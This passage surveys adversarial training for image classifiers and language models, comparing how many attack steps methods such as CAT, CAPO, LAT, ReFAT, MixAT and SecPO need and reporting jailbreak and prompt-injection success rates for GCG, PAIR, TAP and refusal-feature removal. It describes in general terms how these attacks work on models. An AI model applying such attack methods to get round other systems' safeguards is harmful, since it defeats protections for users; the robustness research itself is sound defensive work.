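Researchers are still proposing new explanations for catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer, and suggests that the network learns to recognise the training perturbation as a trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift that the training loss does not reflect.

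The number of remedies has also grown. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, and noise is only one of these strategies. Some methods adjust the step size during training, for example by comparing each image's starting noise with the direction of its gradient. Others start the attack from perturbations saved earlier in the run. *SORA* describes the collapse as more common in single-step training but not unique to it, which is consistent with the two-step results above. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing the fast methods, which have often differed in network, schedule and test attack. Free training is also still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to produce the robust models for its experiments.

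### How the savings compare with those on text

Pixels are already numbers, so attacks on image classifiers never needed a slow search like GCG. A faster attack could reduce training compute by at most PGD's factor of K + 1.

| Comparison | Ratio | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Images: seven-step PGD to free training, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | Minutes |
| Images: two-step PGD to free training, ImageNet | 3.5 | Minutes |
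| Images: seven-step PGD to one step, CIFAR-10, both to 45% robust accuracy | 2.8 | Minutes |
| Images: free training to one step, ImageNet | 4.3 | Hours |
| Images: ten-step PGD to one step | 5.5 | Model passes |
| Text: R2D2 to CAT or CAPO, one attacked prompt | 128.5 | Model passes |
| Text: R2D2 to CAT, whole run | 9.6 | A100 hours |
| Text: ten-step to one-step CAPO | 4 | Model passes |
| Text: ten-step to one-step CAT | 1.9 | Model passes |

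De Jorge and colleagues put ten-step PGD at ten times the compute of N-FGSM, counting only attack steps. With the weight update included, PGD needs 11 forward-backward passes and N-FGSM needs 2, a ratio of 5.5. On images, faster methods can reduce compute by a factor in the tens only when the slow method takes many steps, as in the 30-step ImageNet run, which would use about thirty times as much compute as free training.

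Developers who use CAT or CAPO already save a lot of compute by replacing GCG. Cutting their attack from ten steps to one would save less than it does on images, because the rest of each update takes more passes. For CAT, the change would reduce passes by at most a factor of 1.9 and bring the risk that researchers found in single-step training on images.

### What differs in a language model

Whether that risk is as large on text is uncertain, because the two settings differ in at least four ways.

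All the image studies above cap the change to each pixel value, whereas CAT and CAPO cap the Euclidean length of each token's perturbation, so the 8/255 or 10/255 at which single-step image training failed cannot be converted into a radius for token embeddings. Gradient alignment can still be measured in language models, since it needs only the gradients at a prompt's embeddings and at a random point nearby. Measuring it would take four passes per prompt and would show whether the loss is close enough to linear for a one-step attack.

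An early ImageNet experiment suggests that a model can learn a shortcut even when the attack is targeted, as attacks on language models are. Shafahi and colleagues report that Kurakin and co-workers trained a network against a targeted single-step attack, and that it resisted such attacks but failed completely against a targeted multi-step one. Language-model training may make a shortcut even easier to learn. In CAT, every perturbed prompt is paired with the same refusal, and ordinary conversations are never perturbed. A model could therefore lower its loss by treating the perturbation as a signal to refuse, much like the trigger in the backdoor account. A single-step attack would make that signal easier to learn because its perturbations are all of one kind.

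Image researchers usually train from random weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved for a simple network that random weights give well-aligned gradients, which is why single-step training begins well and fails later. CAT and CAPO start from a pretrained model, so that proof doesn't apply to them. The pretrained model's loss could already curve sharply within the radius at the first update. The single step would then be weak from the start, and there would be no sudden collapse to notice.

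Finally, language-model runs are very short and may end before a collapse can develop. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, the collapses at epochs 13 and 23 came after roughly 5,000 and 9,000 weight updates. CAT makes 780 updates and CAPO 360, or about two epochs and one epoch on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the size of each update also matters, and Xhonneux and colleagues change only small added matrices, not the full weights.

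A developer doesn't have to settle these questions before training, because the check that image researchers used to detect a collapse would take little compute on text. Suppose a CAT run uses a one-step attack, and after each of its five epochs the developer runs a 50-step PGD attack on one batch of eight harmful prompts. Each check takes 800 passes, so the five checks add about 3% to the run's 122,000 passes.

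## Language-model experiments that change the number of attack steps

At least two experiments on language models vary the number of attack steps. Xhonneux and colleagues compared one step with ten on a small model, and their results suggest that a single step may be enough. *SecPO* compares five steps with ten on a larger model. Ten steps gave more robustness but a less useful model, though the cause may be the size of the perturbation rather than the number of steps.

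### One step against ten on Gemma

Xhonneux and colleagues present their one-step run as a preliminary experiment. They trained the two-billion-weight Gemma model with CAPO and cut the attack from ten steps to one, which needs a quarter as many model passes. They set the step size α equal to the radius ε, so that one step could cover the whole radius, and kept the other settings the same. They also trained Gemma with the same loss and no attack, so the runs cover K = 0, 1 and 10 attack steps.

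The table shows how often GCG succeeded against each model on 40 prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the two ARC tests use school science questions. For zero steps and one step, the paper gives only the change from the original model, so the GCG rates in those rows were calculated by assuming that the original model's rate was also 70%.

| Attack steps in CAPO training | GCG success rate | Change in MMLU | Change in ARC-Easy | Change in ARC-Challenge |
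|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 70% | – | – | – |
| 0 | 67.5% | −0.1 points | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| 1 | 7.5% | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 17.5% | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first attack step. Training without an attack stopped GCG on only one more prompt, while training with one step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points and training with ten steps lowered it by 52.5. The attack is therefore essential to CAPO's robustness on this model, but the table shows no benefit from the nine extra steps.

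GCG succeeded on three of 40 prompts against the one-step model and seven of 40 against the ten-step model. This ten-point difference makes the one-step model look slightly more robust, but a gap of at least four prompts would appear about 30% of the time if the two models were equally robust.

Repeated tests of a single method have differed by just as much. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the released CAT version of Zephyr on 40 prompts, and GCG succeeded on 15%. *MIXAT* reports 5% for the same released model, also on 40 prompts. When the two teams retrained the model, GCG succeeded on 22.5% and 12.5%, respectively. These four results span 17.5 points, so a ten-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence about the effect of K.

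The one-step and ten-step models also scored similarly on usefulness. The one-step model lost 1.1 points more on a 5,700-question MMLU test, only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. The comparison with the zero-step model is more informative. Gemma's ARC scores rose by about ten points when it trained without an attack and fell when it trained with one. Relative to the zero-step model, the attack lowered ARC-Easy by 14 points with one step and 12 with ten, several times the loss measured against the original model.

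Gemma may not represent other models either. Zhang and colleagues trained three seven-billion-parameter models with ordinary ten-step CAPO, and GCG succeeded on none of the prompts for Llama 2, 22.5% for Zephyr and 55% for Mistral. With this much variation between models, we can't use one model's result for the one-step method to predict how the method would do on another.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only with GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose candidate tokens. If one-step training produced gradients that mislead an attacker, GCG would do worse and the model would look more robust than it is. AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, need no gradients and could have helped to rule this out. Against the ten-step Gemma model, they succeeded on 5% and 12.5% of prompts, respectively.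 The experiment does not show how they would do against the one-step model, or whether a multi-step embedding attack at the training radius would break it.

### What the attack adds to training without one

Two other sets of experiments compare training with and without an embedding-space attack. In *MIXAT*, one version of Zephyr was trained on harmful requests that another model had reworded, with no perturbation of the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell from 85% to 55%. MixAT, which adds CAT's kind of perturbation to reworded and plain requests, lowered it to 12.5%. At least one of the attacks worked on 77.5% of requests after training without the perturbation and on 15% after training with it.

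Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without attacks on its embeddings and hidden states during training. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which neither of the K comparisons did. Refusal training alone lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the training attacks lowered it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate was 14.3% after refusal training alone and 3.3% with the training attacks.

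In both cases, adding the attack to training cut GCG's success rate about fourfold. Without an attack, CAPO achieved almost nothing on Gemma, while refusal training achieved most of the gain on Llama 3. The cause of this difference is uncertain because the experiments used different training data, losses and grading models. Both experiments show that some attack is useful, but neither tried a small number of steps, so they don't show how strong the attack must be.

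### Five steps against ten on Llama 3.1

The inner attack in *SecPO* added ten embedding vectors to the injected instruction in each training example. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the", "and" and "to", and an optimiser adjusted them for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B more likely to follow the instruction. The outer update then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one.

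The researchers tried placing the ten vectors in scattered gaps in the injected text, together at a boundary between sentences, or together at the end. For comparison, they trained one model on fixed text injections with no optimisation. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Injections used in training | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
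|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Scattered vectors, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered vectors, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Sentence boundary, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Sentence boundary, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

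Ten steps gave a lower attack success rate than five in every position, by between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points. If the success rates cover all 9,160 examples in the benchmark, the smallest difference is about 100 examples, which is too many to be sampling noise. That difference could still come from variation between training runs, because the table has only one run per setting.

The extra steps also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The paper reports six measures of usefulness for each of the three positions, and ten steps scored lower than five in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The worst case was the sentence boundary, where MMLU-Pro fell by 19.3 points while robustness rose by 1.1 points. The uncertainty on an MMLU-Pro score is about one point either way, so it doesn't explain the drop in that run.

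The position of the vectors mattered about as much as the number of attack steps. Five steps with the vectors at a sentence boundary gave a lower success rate than ten steps with scattered vectors (3.3% against 4.4%) and a higher MMLU-Pro score. Between these settings, a developer would do better to move the vectors than to double the attack's compute.

None of the six models beat the one trained on fixed text, and *SecPO* uses text attacks for the rest of its experiments. But the test favoured that baseline, because the benchmark appears to use six fixed injections, four of which place an instruction at the start or end of the data, as the baseline's training examples did. Attacks on an earlier defence, trained with the same loss on fixed injections, had single-digit success rates on such tests but succeeded over 95% of the time when they adapted to the model. So neither the difference between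 1.8% and 2.2% nor the difference between the five-step and ten-step results shows which model would better resist a determined attacker.

### How far the attack can move

The two experiments also treat the size of the perturbation differently. In CAT and CAPO, each signed step changes every coordinate of a token's embedding by α. If the embedding has d coordinates, the step has Euclidean length α√d. Steps that all point the same way add up to K times that length, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed ball only if

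$$K\,\alpha\,\sqrt{d}\;\ge\;\varepsilon$$

Fu and Wang instead divide the gradient by its length, so each step has length α and the condition is Kα ≥ ε.

The table applies this to the published settings. The embedding width d is 2,048 for Gemma, 3,072 for Phi-3-mini and 4,096 for the seven-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the smallest number of steps that could reach the radius.

| Training run | K | Step size α | Radius ε | Norm and step rule | Steps needed to reach ε |
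|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT on Gemma | 10 | 0.001 | 0.3 | Euclidean per token, signed | 7 |
| CAT on Phi-3-mini | 10 | 0.001 | 0.3 | Same | 6 |
| CAT on Mistral and Llama 2 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | Same | 8 |
| CAT on Zephyr | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.075 | Same | 12 |
| CAPO on Gemma | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Same | 3 |
| CAPO on Phi-3-mini | 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | Same | 1 |
| One-step CAPO on Gemma | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Same | 1 |
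| CAT as run by Fu and Wang | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Euclidean per token, gradient divided by its length | 5 |
| LAT | 8 | – | One per layer | Euclidean | – |
| MixAT | – | – | – | Euclidean, around plain or reworded requests | – |
| WARDEN | Same as the base method | Same | Same | Same | – |

By this formula, the Zephyr attack can't reach its radius of ε = 0.075, because ten steps of length 0.0064 cover at most 0.064. Adding steps would therefore make the perturbation longer as well as better aimed. For CAPO on Phi-3-mini, the first of the ten steps already passes the radius, and the other nine only adjust the direction of the perturbation.

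The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a real attack rarely keeps the same sign in every coordinate from step to step. If the signs at successive steps were unrelated, the length would grow with the square root of K. On Mistral, the attack would then end at about 0.02 after ten steps, well inside the radius of 0.05. The true length is probably between 0.02 and 0.064.

These results depend on details that Xhonneux and colleagues leave unclear. Their main text gives ε = 0.1 for both Gemma and Phi-3-mini, but their appendix gives 0.3 for CAT on both models and 0.05 for CAPO on Phi-3-mini. With ε = 0.1, CAT would reach the radius after three steps on Gemma and two on Phi-3-mini. In the main text, they also set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, but they don't explain whether the step size scales in the same way. If both scale, the table doesn't change.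 If only ε does, CAT can reach the radius on Mistral and Llama 2 only when the average embedding is shorter than about 1.28, and on Zephyr only when it is shorter than about 0.85.

The published step sizes support the signed formula. If the code divided each gradient by its length, ten steps of 0.0001 would move an embedding by at most 0.001, or 2% of the radius used for Mistral. The attack would then barely change the prompt, making it hard to explain why training against it worked.

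If a developer cut K on Mistral without lengthening the steps, five steps could cover at most 64% of the radius and one step 13%. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this in their one-step run by setting the step size α equal to the radius ε. A signed step of that size has length 4.5 on Gemma, and the projection shrinks it back to 0.1. The one-step and ten-step attacks could both reach the same radius, so comparing them isolates the benefit of the extra steps, though the results are noisy.

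The comparison in *SecPO* doesn't separate the effect of a better search from the effect of a larger attack radius. Its attack has no stated radius, and the optimiser, AdamW, moves each coordinate by roughly its learning rate at each step as long as the gradient keeps its sign. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and 4,096 coordinates, an added vector could move about 0.16 in five steps and 0.32 in ten, so doubling the number of steps doubled the distance the attack could cover. One would expect a larger radius to make the model more robust and less useful, even if the search did not improve. Running ten steps at half the learning rate would separate the two explanations, because the vectors could then travel only as far as they did in five steps.

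### What happens when the radius changes

Xhonneux and colleagues kept ten attack steps and varied the radius ε from 0.00125 to 0.3 across seven Gemma models trained with CAPO. They also varied β, which sets how strongly the model must prefer the safe answer. They measured usefulness by MMLU and robustness by the loss that GCG reached on the harmful answer, where a higher loss means a more robust model. Some models were robust but useless, and others were slightly more useful than the original and less robust.

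The main text and the appendix disagree about the effect of a larger radius ε. The main text reports that it makes the model more robust and less useful. According to the appendix, raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 lowered the GCG loss from about 14.9 to nearly zero, which means the attack succeeds easily, and raised MMLU from 0 to about 0.39, the original Gemma's score. Training has hardly changed a model with a GCG loss near zero and the original MMLU score. That fits the smallest radius better than the largest, so the appendix probably has the order reversed.

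Reversing the order would leave a discrepancy, however, because the model trained at ε = 0.1 would then have an MMLU score of zero, whereas the main CAPO model, trained at the same radius, scored 37.5%. The sweep is good evidence that robustness and usefulness trade off, but developers can't use it to choose a radius.

Varying ε also changes the effect of the ten attack steps. A signed step on Gemma has length 0.045. At a radius of 0.0125, each step is over three times as long as the radius, so the projection discards most of it and the latest gradient largely determines the perturbation. At a radius of 0.3, the attack takes seven steps to reach the edge, leaving three to refine its direction. The sweep does not show whether a model trained at a large radius would benefit from more steps.

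In an appendix, Fu and Wang vary the radius from 0 to 0.1 on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Qwen 2.5. On Vicuna, models trained with CAT quickly became less useful as the radius grew. Adding their regulariser for the embedding matrix reduced this loss and kept robustness similar. On Qwen, CAT was very sensitive to the radius, and above 0.02 the regularised version was more robust in most cases.

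If the sweep used ten steps of length 0.01 throughout, the attack could reach a radius of 0.02 in two steps and use the other eight to improve its direction. It could reach a radius of 0.1 only by taking all ten steps in the same direction. The search would then have been least thorough for the models trained at the largest radii, so the sweep may understate how much training against a strong attack at those radii would change the model.

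A stronger attack can also stop training from working. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius for each experiment by trying several values. When they used LAT to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, they needed a smaller radius for attacks on one of the earlier layers, because the model otherwise failed to unlearn. A developer who adds steps may have to reduce the radius, so the best K may depend on the radius.

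### Settings that look alike but mean different things

The symbols in these papers are easy to confuse. In *MIXAT*, α is the probability that a batch uses reworded requests, not a step size. In WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' method, ε limits how unevenly training may weight its examples, not the size of a perturbation.

The compute per attack step also varies between methods. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an attack for LAT that raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the safe one, so each step processes two sequences, compared with one in CAT. Eight LAT steps would therefore process as many sequences as 16 CAT steps. Sheshadri and colleagues put LAT's total at nine times the passes of refusal training without an attack, which fits the eight steps in the table if the count leaves out ordinary conversations.

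Changes outside the inner attack can shift the results more than changing K has in the experiments reported so far. Fu and Wang relaxed the thresholds at which CAT clamps its toward and away losses. A judge then preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's 36.7% of the time, up from 23.6%, compared with 76.9% before adversarial training. Comparing two values of K is therefore meaningful only if these thresholds stay the same.

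WARDEN, a larger change of this kind, keeps the attack unchanged and gives more weight to the examples on which the attack reached a high loss. On Mistral, one version of WARDEN cut GCG's success rate against a CAPO model from 55% to 27.5% with the same number of attack steps. On Zephyr, it cut the rate from 22.5% to 5%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. So at least for CAPO on Mistral, a developer could gain a lot of robustness without a stronger attack.

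But the reweighting relies on the attack to identify the hard examples. The weight of an example is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)), where L is the loss that the attack reached and λ and κ control how sharply the weights differ. If λ + κ is 0.5 and a short attack stops one unit below the loss that a longer attack would have reached on one example, that example's weight relative to the others falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Training would then give the least weight to the prompts on which the attack failed to find the weakness. WARDEN may therefore need more attack steps than the methods it builds on. Zhang and colleagues kept the base method's number of attack steps in every run and tuned only WARDEN's own settings (the limit on the weights, κ and the treatment of λ).

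## Reused, approximated and precomputed attacks

Developers can also cut the attack's compute without reducing K by running the search on a smaller model, or by skipping the search and training on a ready-made direction or saved attacks. R2D2 already does this in part with its pool of prompts, as does free adversarial training with its leftover perturbations. The number of passes is a poor guide to how well such an attack works. In one experiment below, two attacks used the same compute, but GCG broke one of the resulting models on 33% of examples and the other on 95%.

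### Searching on a pruned copy of the model

He and colleagues speed up latent adversarial training by running PGD on a pruned copy of the model, which has some neurons removed. They then add the resulting perturbation to the full model's hidden states and update that model. They prune only the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

To decide which neurons to keep, they give each neuron j a score:

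$$s_j=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\left|\,a_{t,j}(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{t,j}}\right|$$

Here a is how strongly the neuron fires on token t of text x, and the derivative is how much the loss ℓ changes if the neuron fires slightly more. Their product estimates how much the loss depends on the neuron, so a neuron scores low if it hardly ever fires or if its firing doesn't affect the loss. He and colleagues add up the products over a small set of unattacked training texts, rank all the neurons in one list, and keep the top 75%.

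They compared this rule with two others. One removes neurons at random, and the other keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes of text, without using the loss. The table shows GCG's success rate on 100 film reviews against a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model trained with each kind of copy.

| MLP neurons removed | Rule for choosing them | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|
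| None | – | 26% |
| 25% | Activation times gradient | 33% |
| 25% | Random | 95% |
| 25% | Difference between classes | 97% |
| 50% | Activation times gradient | 89% |
| 75% | Activation times gradient | 95% |

GCG succeeded on 97% of reviews when the model had no defence. Training with the randomly pruned copy therefore gave almost no protection, although PGD took the same eight steps and used the same compute as with the well-chosen copy. Accuracy on unattacked reviews stayed high under all three rules, so it did not show that PGD had failed.

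Cutting from 100% to 75% of the neurons looks almost harmless to the attack, but the rise from 26% to 33% is only about one standard error. On a spam-filtering task, the same cut lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that light pruning can remove neurons that add noise to the attack's direction. Cutting half the neurons raised the rate to 76% on the spam task, so this larger cut ruined the attack on both tasks.

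He and colleagues estimate that removing 25% of the MLP neurons cuts the operations in a training step by only 19.6%, and their published formula and total for Pythia imply a cut nearer 15%. Running six PGD steps instead of eight on the full model would reduce operations by about 21%. They don't report a six-step run, so it is unclear whether a developer should prune the model or shorten the attack.

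The complete method was also weaker than ordinary LAT, which held GCG to 14% on the same model and task. The gap was 19 points, and it was 12 points even without pruning. He and colleagues also froze the model and trained only a small edit to the hidden states at one layer, with a smaller attack radius, which probably explains most of the gap.

### What the theorem on the pruned copy covers

He and colleagues prove a limit on how much the copy weakens the attack. Suppose PGD has reached some point at step s. Let G_s be the difference in loss, measured on the full model, between a step in the full model's direction and a step in the copy's direction from that point. Then, with high probability,

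$$\sum_{s=1}^{K} G_s \;\le\; C\,\alpha\sum_{s=1}^{K} M_s + o(K\alpha),\qquad M_s=\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{removed}}\big|a_{s,j}\,r_{s,j}\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

C is a constant, α is the step size, and r is the gradient of the loss at the neuron. M_s therefore measures how much the removed neurons contributed, and the last term becomes negligible when the steps are small.

Suppose a layer has four neurons whose products of activation and gradient are 6, 3, 2 and 1. Removing the smallest gives M = 1. Removing one at random gives an average M² of 12.5, or a root-mean-square M of about 3.5, so the bound is about three and a half times looser for the same reduction in compute. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the gap between the rules grows when a few neurons have much larger products than the rest.

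The proof assumes that every removed neuron fires with some minimum strength, and C grows as that minimum shrinks. But the scoring rule tends to remove neurons that hardly fire on ordinary text, which are the ones most likely to break this assumption. An attack on the full model might activate one of these neurons, which an attack on the copy cannot do because the copy lacks them.

The proof also assumes that the copy's gradient equals the full model's gradient minus the removed neurons' contribution. But removing neurons also changes the inputs to later layers, and this effect probably grows with the amount of pruning. M_s counts only neurons in the layer where the perturbation enters, whereas the method prunes the whole model.

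Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem compares the copy with PGD on the full model, not with the true worst case. Any inner gap that PGD leaves on the full model adds to the difference. The theorem gives a good reason to rank neurons by activation times gradient, but a developer would have to test how many to remove.

### One direction instead of a search

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, dispense with the search altogether. They build on a finding by Arditi and co-workers that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the hidden states, called the refusal feature. At each layer, it is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, both taken at the last token of the request:

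$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

Subtracting r from the hidden states of harmful requests moves their average to that of harmless requests. The training method ReFAT does this to the harmful requests in a batch with probability one half and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It subtracts r in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Because the weights change during training, ReFAT recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

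This attack has no steps or radius. The distance between the two averages sets the size of the perturbation, so a developer can't strengthen the attack by raising K.

Yu and colleagues give evidence that removing r resembles a real attack. They compared the hidden states of harmful requests before and after four jailbreak methods, including GCG and PAIR, had modified them. All four methods shifted the hidden states roughly opposite to r. Resetting the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests made the attacks far less successful, which is good evidence that the direction matters to the model's behaviour.

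They also tested whether r approximates the worst perturbation. For each request, they compared it with 99 random directions of the same length and found that the directions taken from the last few layers ranked near the top at weakening refusal. This shows that r is far better than random, but not that it is close to the worst case, because a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The best of 99 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. If the loss is close to linear, a direction with a cosine of 0.05 would usually raise the loss more than all 99, but only a twentieth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

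The next table gives results from Yu and colleagues' experiments on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges. The last column for each model shows results for an attack that removes the refusal feature while the model answers. The pass counts are the total number of forward and backward passes per training example.

| Training | Passes | Llama 3 8B: GCG | PAIR | Feature removed | Mistral 7B: GCG | PAIR | Feature removed |
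|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 2 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 2,572 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 22 | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| LAT | 22 | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | – | – | – |
| ReFAT | 2.5 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

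ReFAT's largest advantage is against removal of the refusal feature, but it trained on nearly the same attack, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. PAIR's lower success rates against ReFAT are better evidence. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded less than half as often against ReFAT as against CAT. On Llama 3, the GCG results for ReFAT and CAT were too similar to show which was more robust. ReFAT preserved the model's usefulness about as well as the other methods did, and the ReFAT model answered at least as many harmless requests that sound dangerous as the CAT model did.

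More compute did not lead to greater robustness in this comparison. R2D2 made over 100 times as many passes as CAT, but GCG, the attack R2D2 trains against, still succeeded nearly twice as often on the R2D2 version of Llama 3 as on the CAT version. The comparison somewhat favours ReFAT, because Yu and colleagues tuned its settings on 40 requests but ran CAT and R2D2 with their defaults.

Yu and colleagues write that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio fits only the forward passes. Counting both forward and backward passes in their table, R2D2 needs about 1,029 times as many as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT need 8.8 times as many. ReFAT adds half a pass per example because it spreads 64 extra requests over four batches of 32. Gemma, the third model they trained, had a batch size of eight, so the same requests would add two passes per example, and CAT would need 5.5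 times as many passes as ReFAT instead of 8.8.

The saving over a whole run would be smaller, because removing the attack would only about halve the passes in Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT run. A developer who already uses CAT would therefore benefit more from ReFAT's robustness under attacks like PAIR than from its speed.

The refusal feature r depends on the requests used to compute its two averages. When GCG broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3, the suffix often pushed the model into Italian or heavy slang, unlike the harmless instructions used to compute r. Yu and colleagues propose using more varied instructions. An embedding attack doesn't have this weakness, because it computes a new gradient for each prompt.

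### Attacks made once on the base model

A developer can also run a full search once, save the results, and train on them in every epoch. With CAT's five epochs, each harmful prompt would need one ten-step attack instead of five, which would cut the average update from 300 passes to 172. An update with a fresh one-step attack would take fewer, 156. CAPO runs for 20 epochs, and saving its attacks would cut the average update from 1,536 passes to 320, fewer than the 384 needed with a fresh one-step attack.

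*MIXAT* compares a fixed version, in which every training attack is generated from the base model before training begins, with its normal version, which generates fresh attacks during training. The two differ mainly in the embedding perturbations, because an outside language model writes the reworded requests in both.

| Model | Attacks in training | Plain harmful request | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack succeeds |
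|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Fresh | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Zephyr | Fixed | 2.5% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fresh | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | 12.5% | 30% | 40% | 55% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the last column, with rises from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Each rise differs from the table by one request out of 40. The number of requests that at least one attack broke rose from 10 to 22 on Llama 3, which is unlikely to be chance, and from 6 to 10 on Zephyr, which could be chance.

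Fixed attacks probably fail because each perturbation is computed from the gradients of the model's weights at the time. After some updates, the model refuses under the saved perturbations and the training loss on them falls, but a new search would find others that still work. The model trained on fixed attacks remained slightly more useful, as one would expect from weaker training. On Llama 3, it answered 56% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 40% for the model trained on fresh attacks.

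### Text attacks stored from another model's training

The stored attacks in *SecPO* worked much better. They are the best injections found for each example during adversarial training of its Llama model, and the researchers reused them to train the larger Qwen model without a new search. If search time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a new search on Qwen would have taken up to about 900 H200 hours.

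The researchers tested the models with three attacks that were not used in training. Genetic evolves injections over many rounds, TAP uses a language model to write and refine them along several branches, and PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith had ten.

| Model | Injections in training | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
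|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Simple templates | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fresh search | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fresh search | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Simple templates | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Stored from Llama | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Stored from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

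The gap between training on stored attacks and training on fresh ones depended heavily on the loss. DPO keeps the trained model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, where the undefended model is easy to hijack. The new loss, SecPO, instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection as its reference. On Llama with DPO, Genetic succeeded on 60.9% of examples after training on stored attacks, compared with 29.2% after training on fresh ones. With SecPO, the stored-attack and fresh-attack models were almost equally robust to Genetic and TAP.

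These runs don't isolate the effect of storing the attacks, because the fresh and stored attacks trained different models. A fresh search on Qwen might have given an even lower rate, and a Llama model retrained on its own stored injections might have done worse than the original. A further experiment holds the loss and model constant by training Qwen with another team's method, once on that team's original injections and once on the stored set. With the stored set, the Genetic attack's success rate was 34.4% instead of 86.7%, and the success rate of attacks on a set of realistic agent tasks was 15.5% instead of 48.4%. So stored attacks are better for training than that team's simple templates, although the experiment doesn't compare them with fresh attacks.

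Two differences may explain why storing attacks hurt MixAT but worked here. First, the SecPO search attacked the Llama model during training, so later injections had to work on a model that had already learned some resistance. MixAT's fixed attacks came from an untrained base model. Second, the injections are readable text that gets a model to treat an instruction as part of its task, a weakness many models share. Embedding perturbations depend much more on one model's weights and can't be added to a model with a different embedding width.

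The transfer tests in *MIXAT* partly support the second explanation. TAP prompts written against a CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on 47.5% of requests against a CAT-trained Llama 3, almost as often as prompts written against that Llama model (50%). GCG suffixes made for the same Zephyr model succeeded on none, compared with 10% for suffixes made for the Llama model. But in most other pairings, the readable TAP prompts also became much less effective when transferred, so a developer can't assume that a stored set will work against a different model.

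### Attacking a model's parts to interpret it

The choice between an attack that takes little compute and a strong one also arises outside safety training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an inner attack to find out how a small language model works. Its method, VPD, splits the weight matrices into many simple pieces and trains them so that the model needs only a few for any given input. If the other pieces are unnecessary, switching off any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

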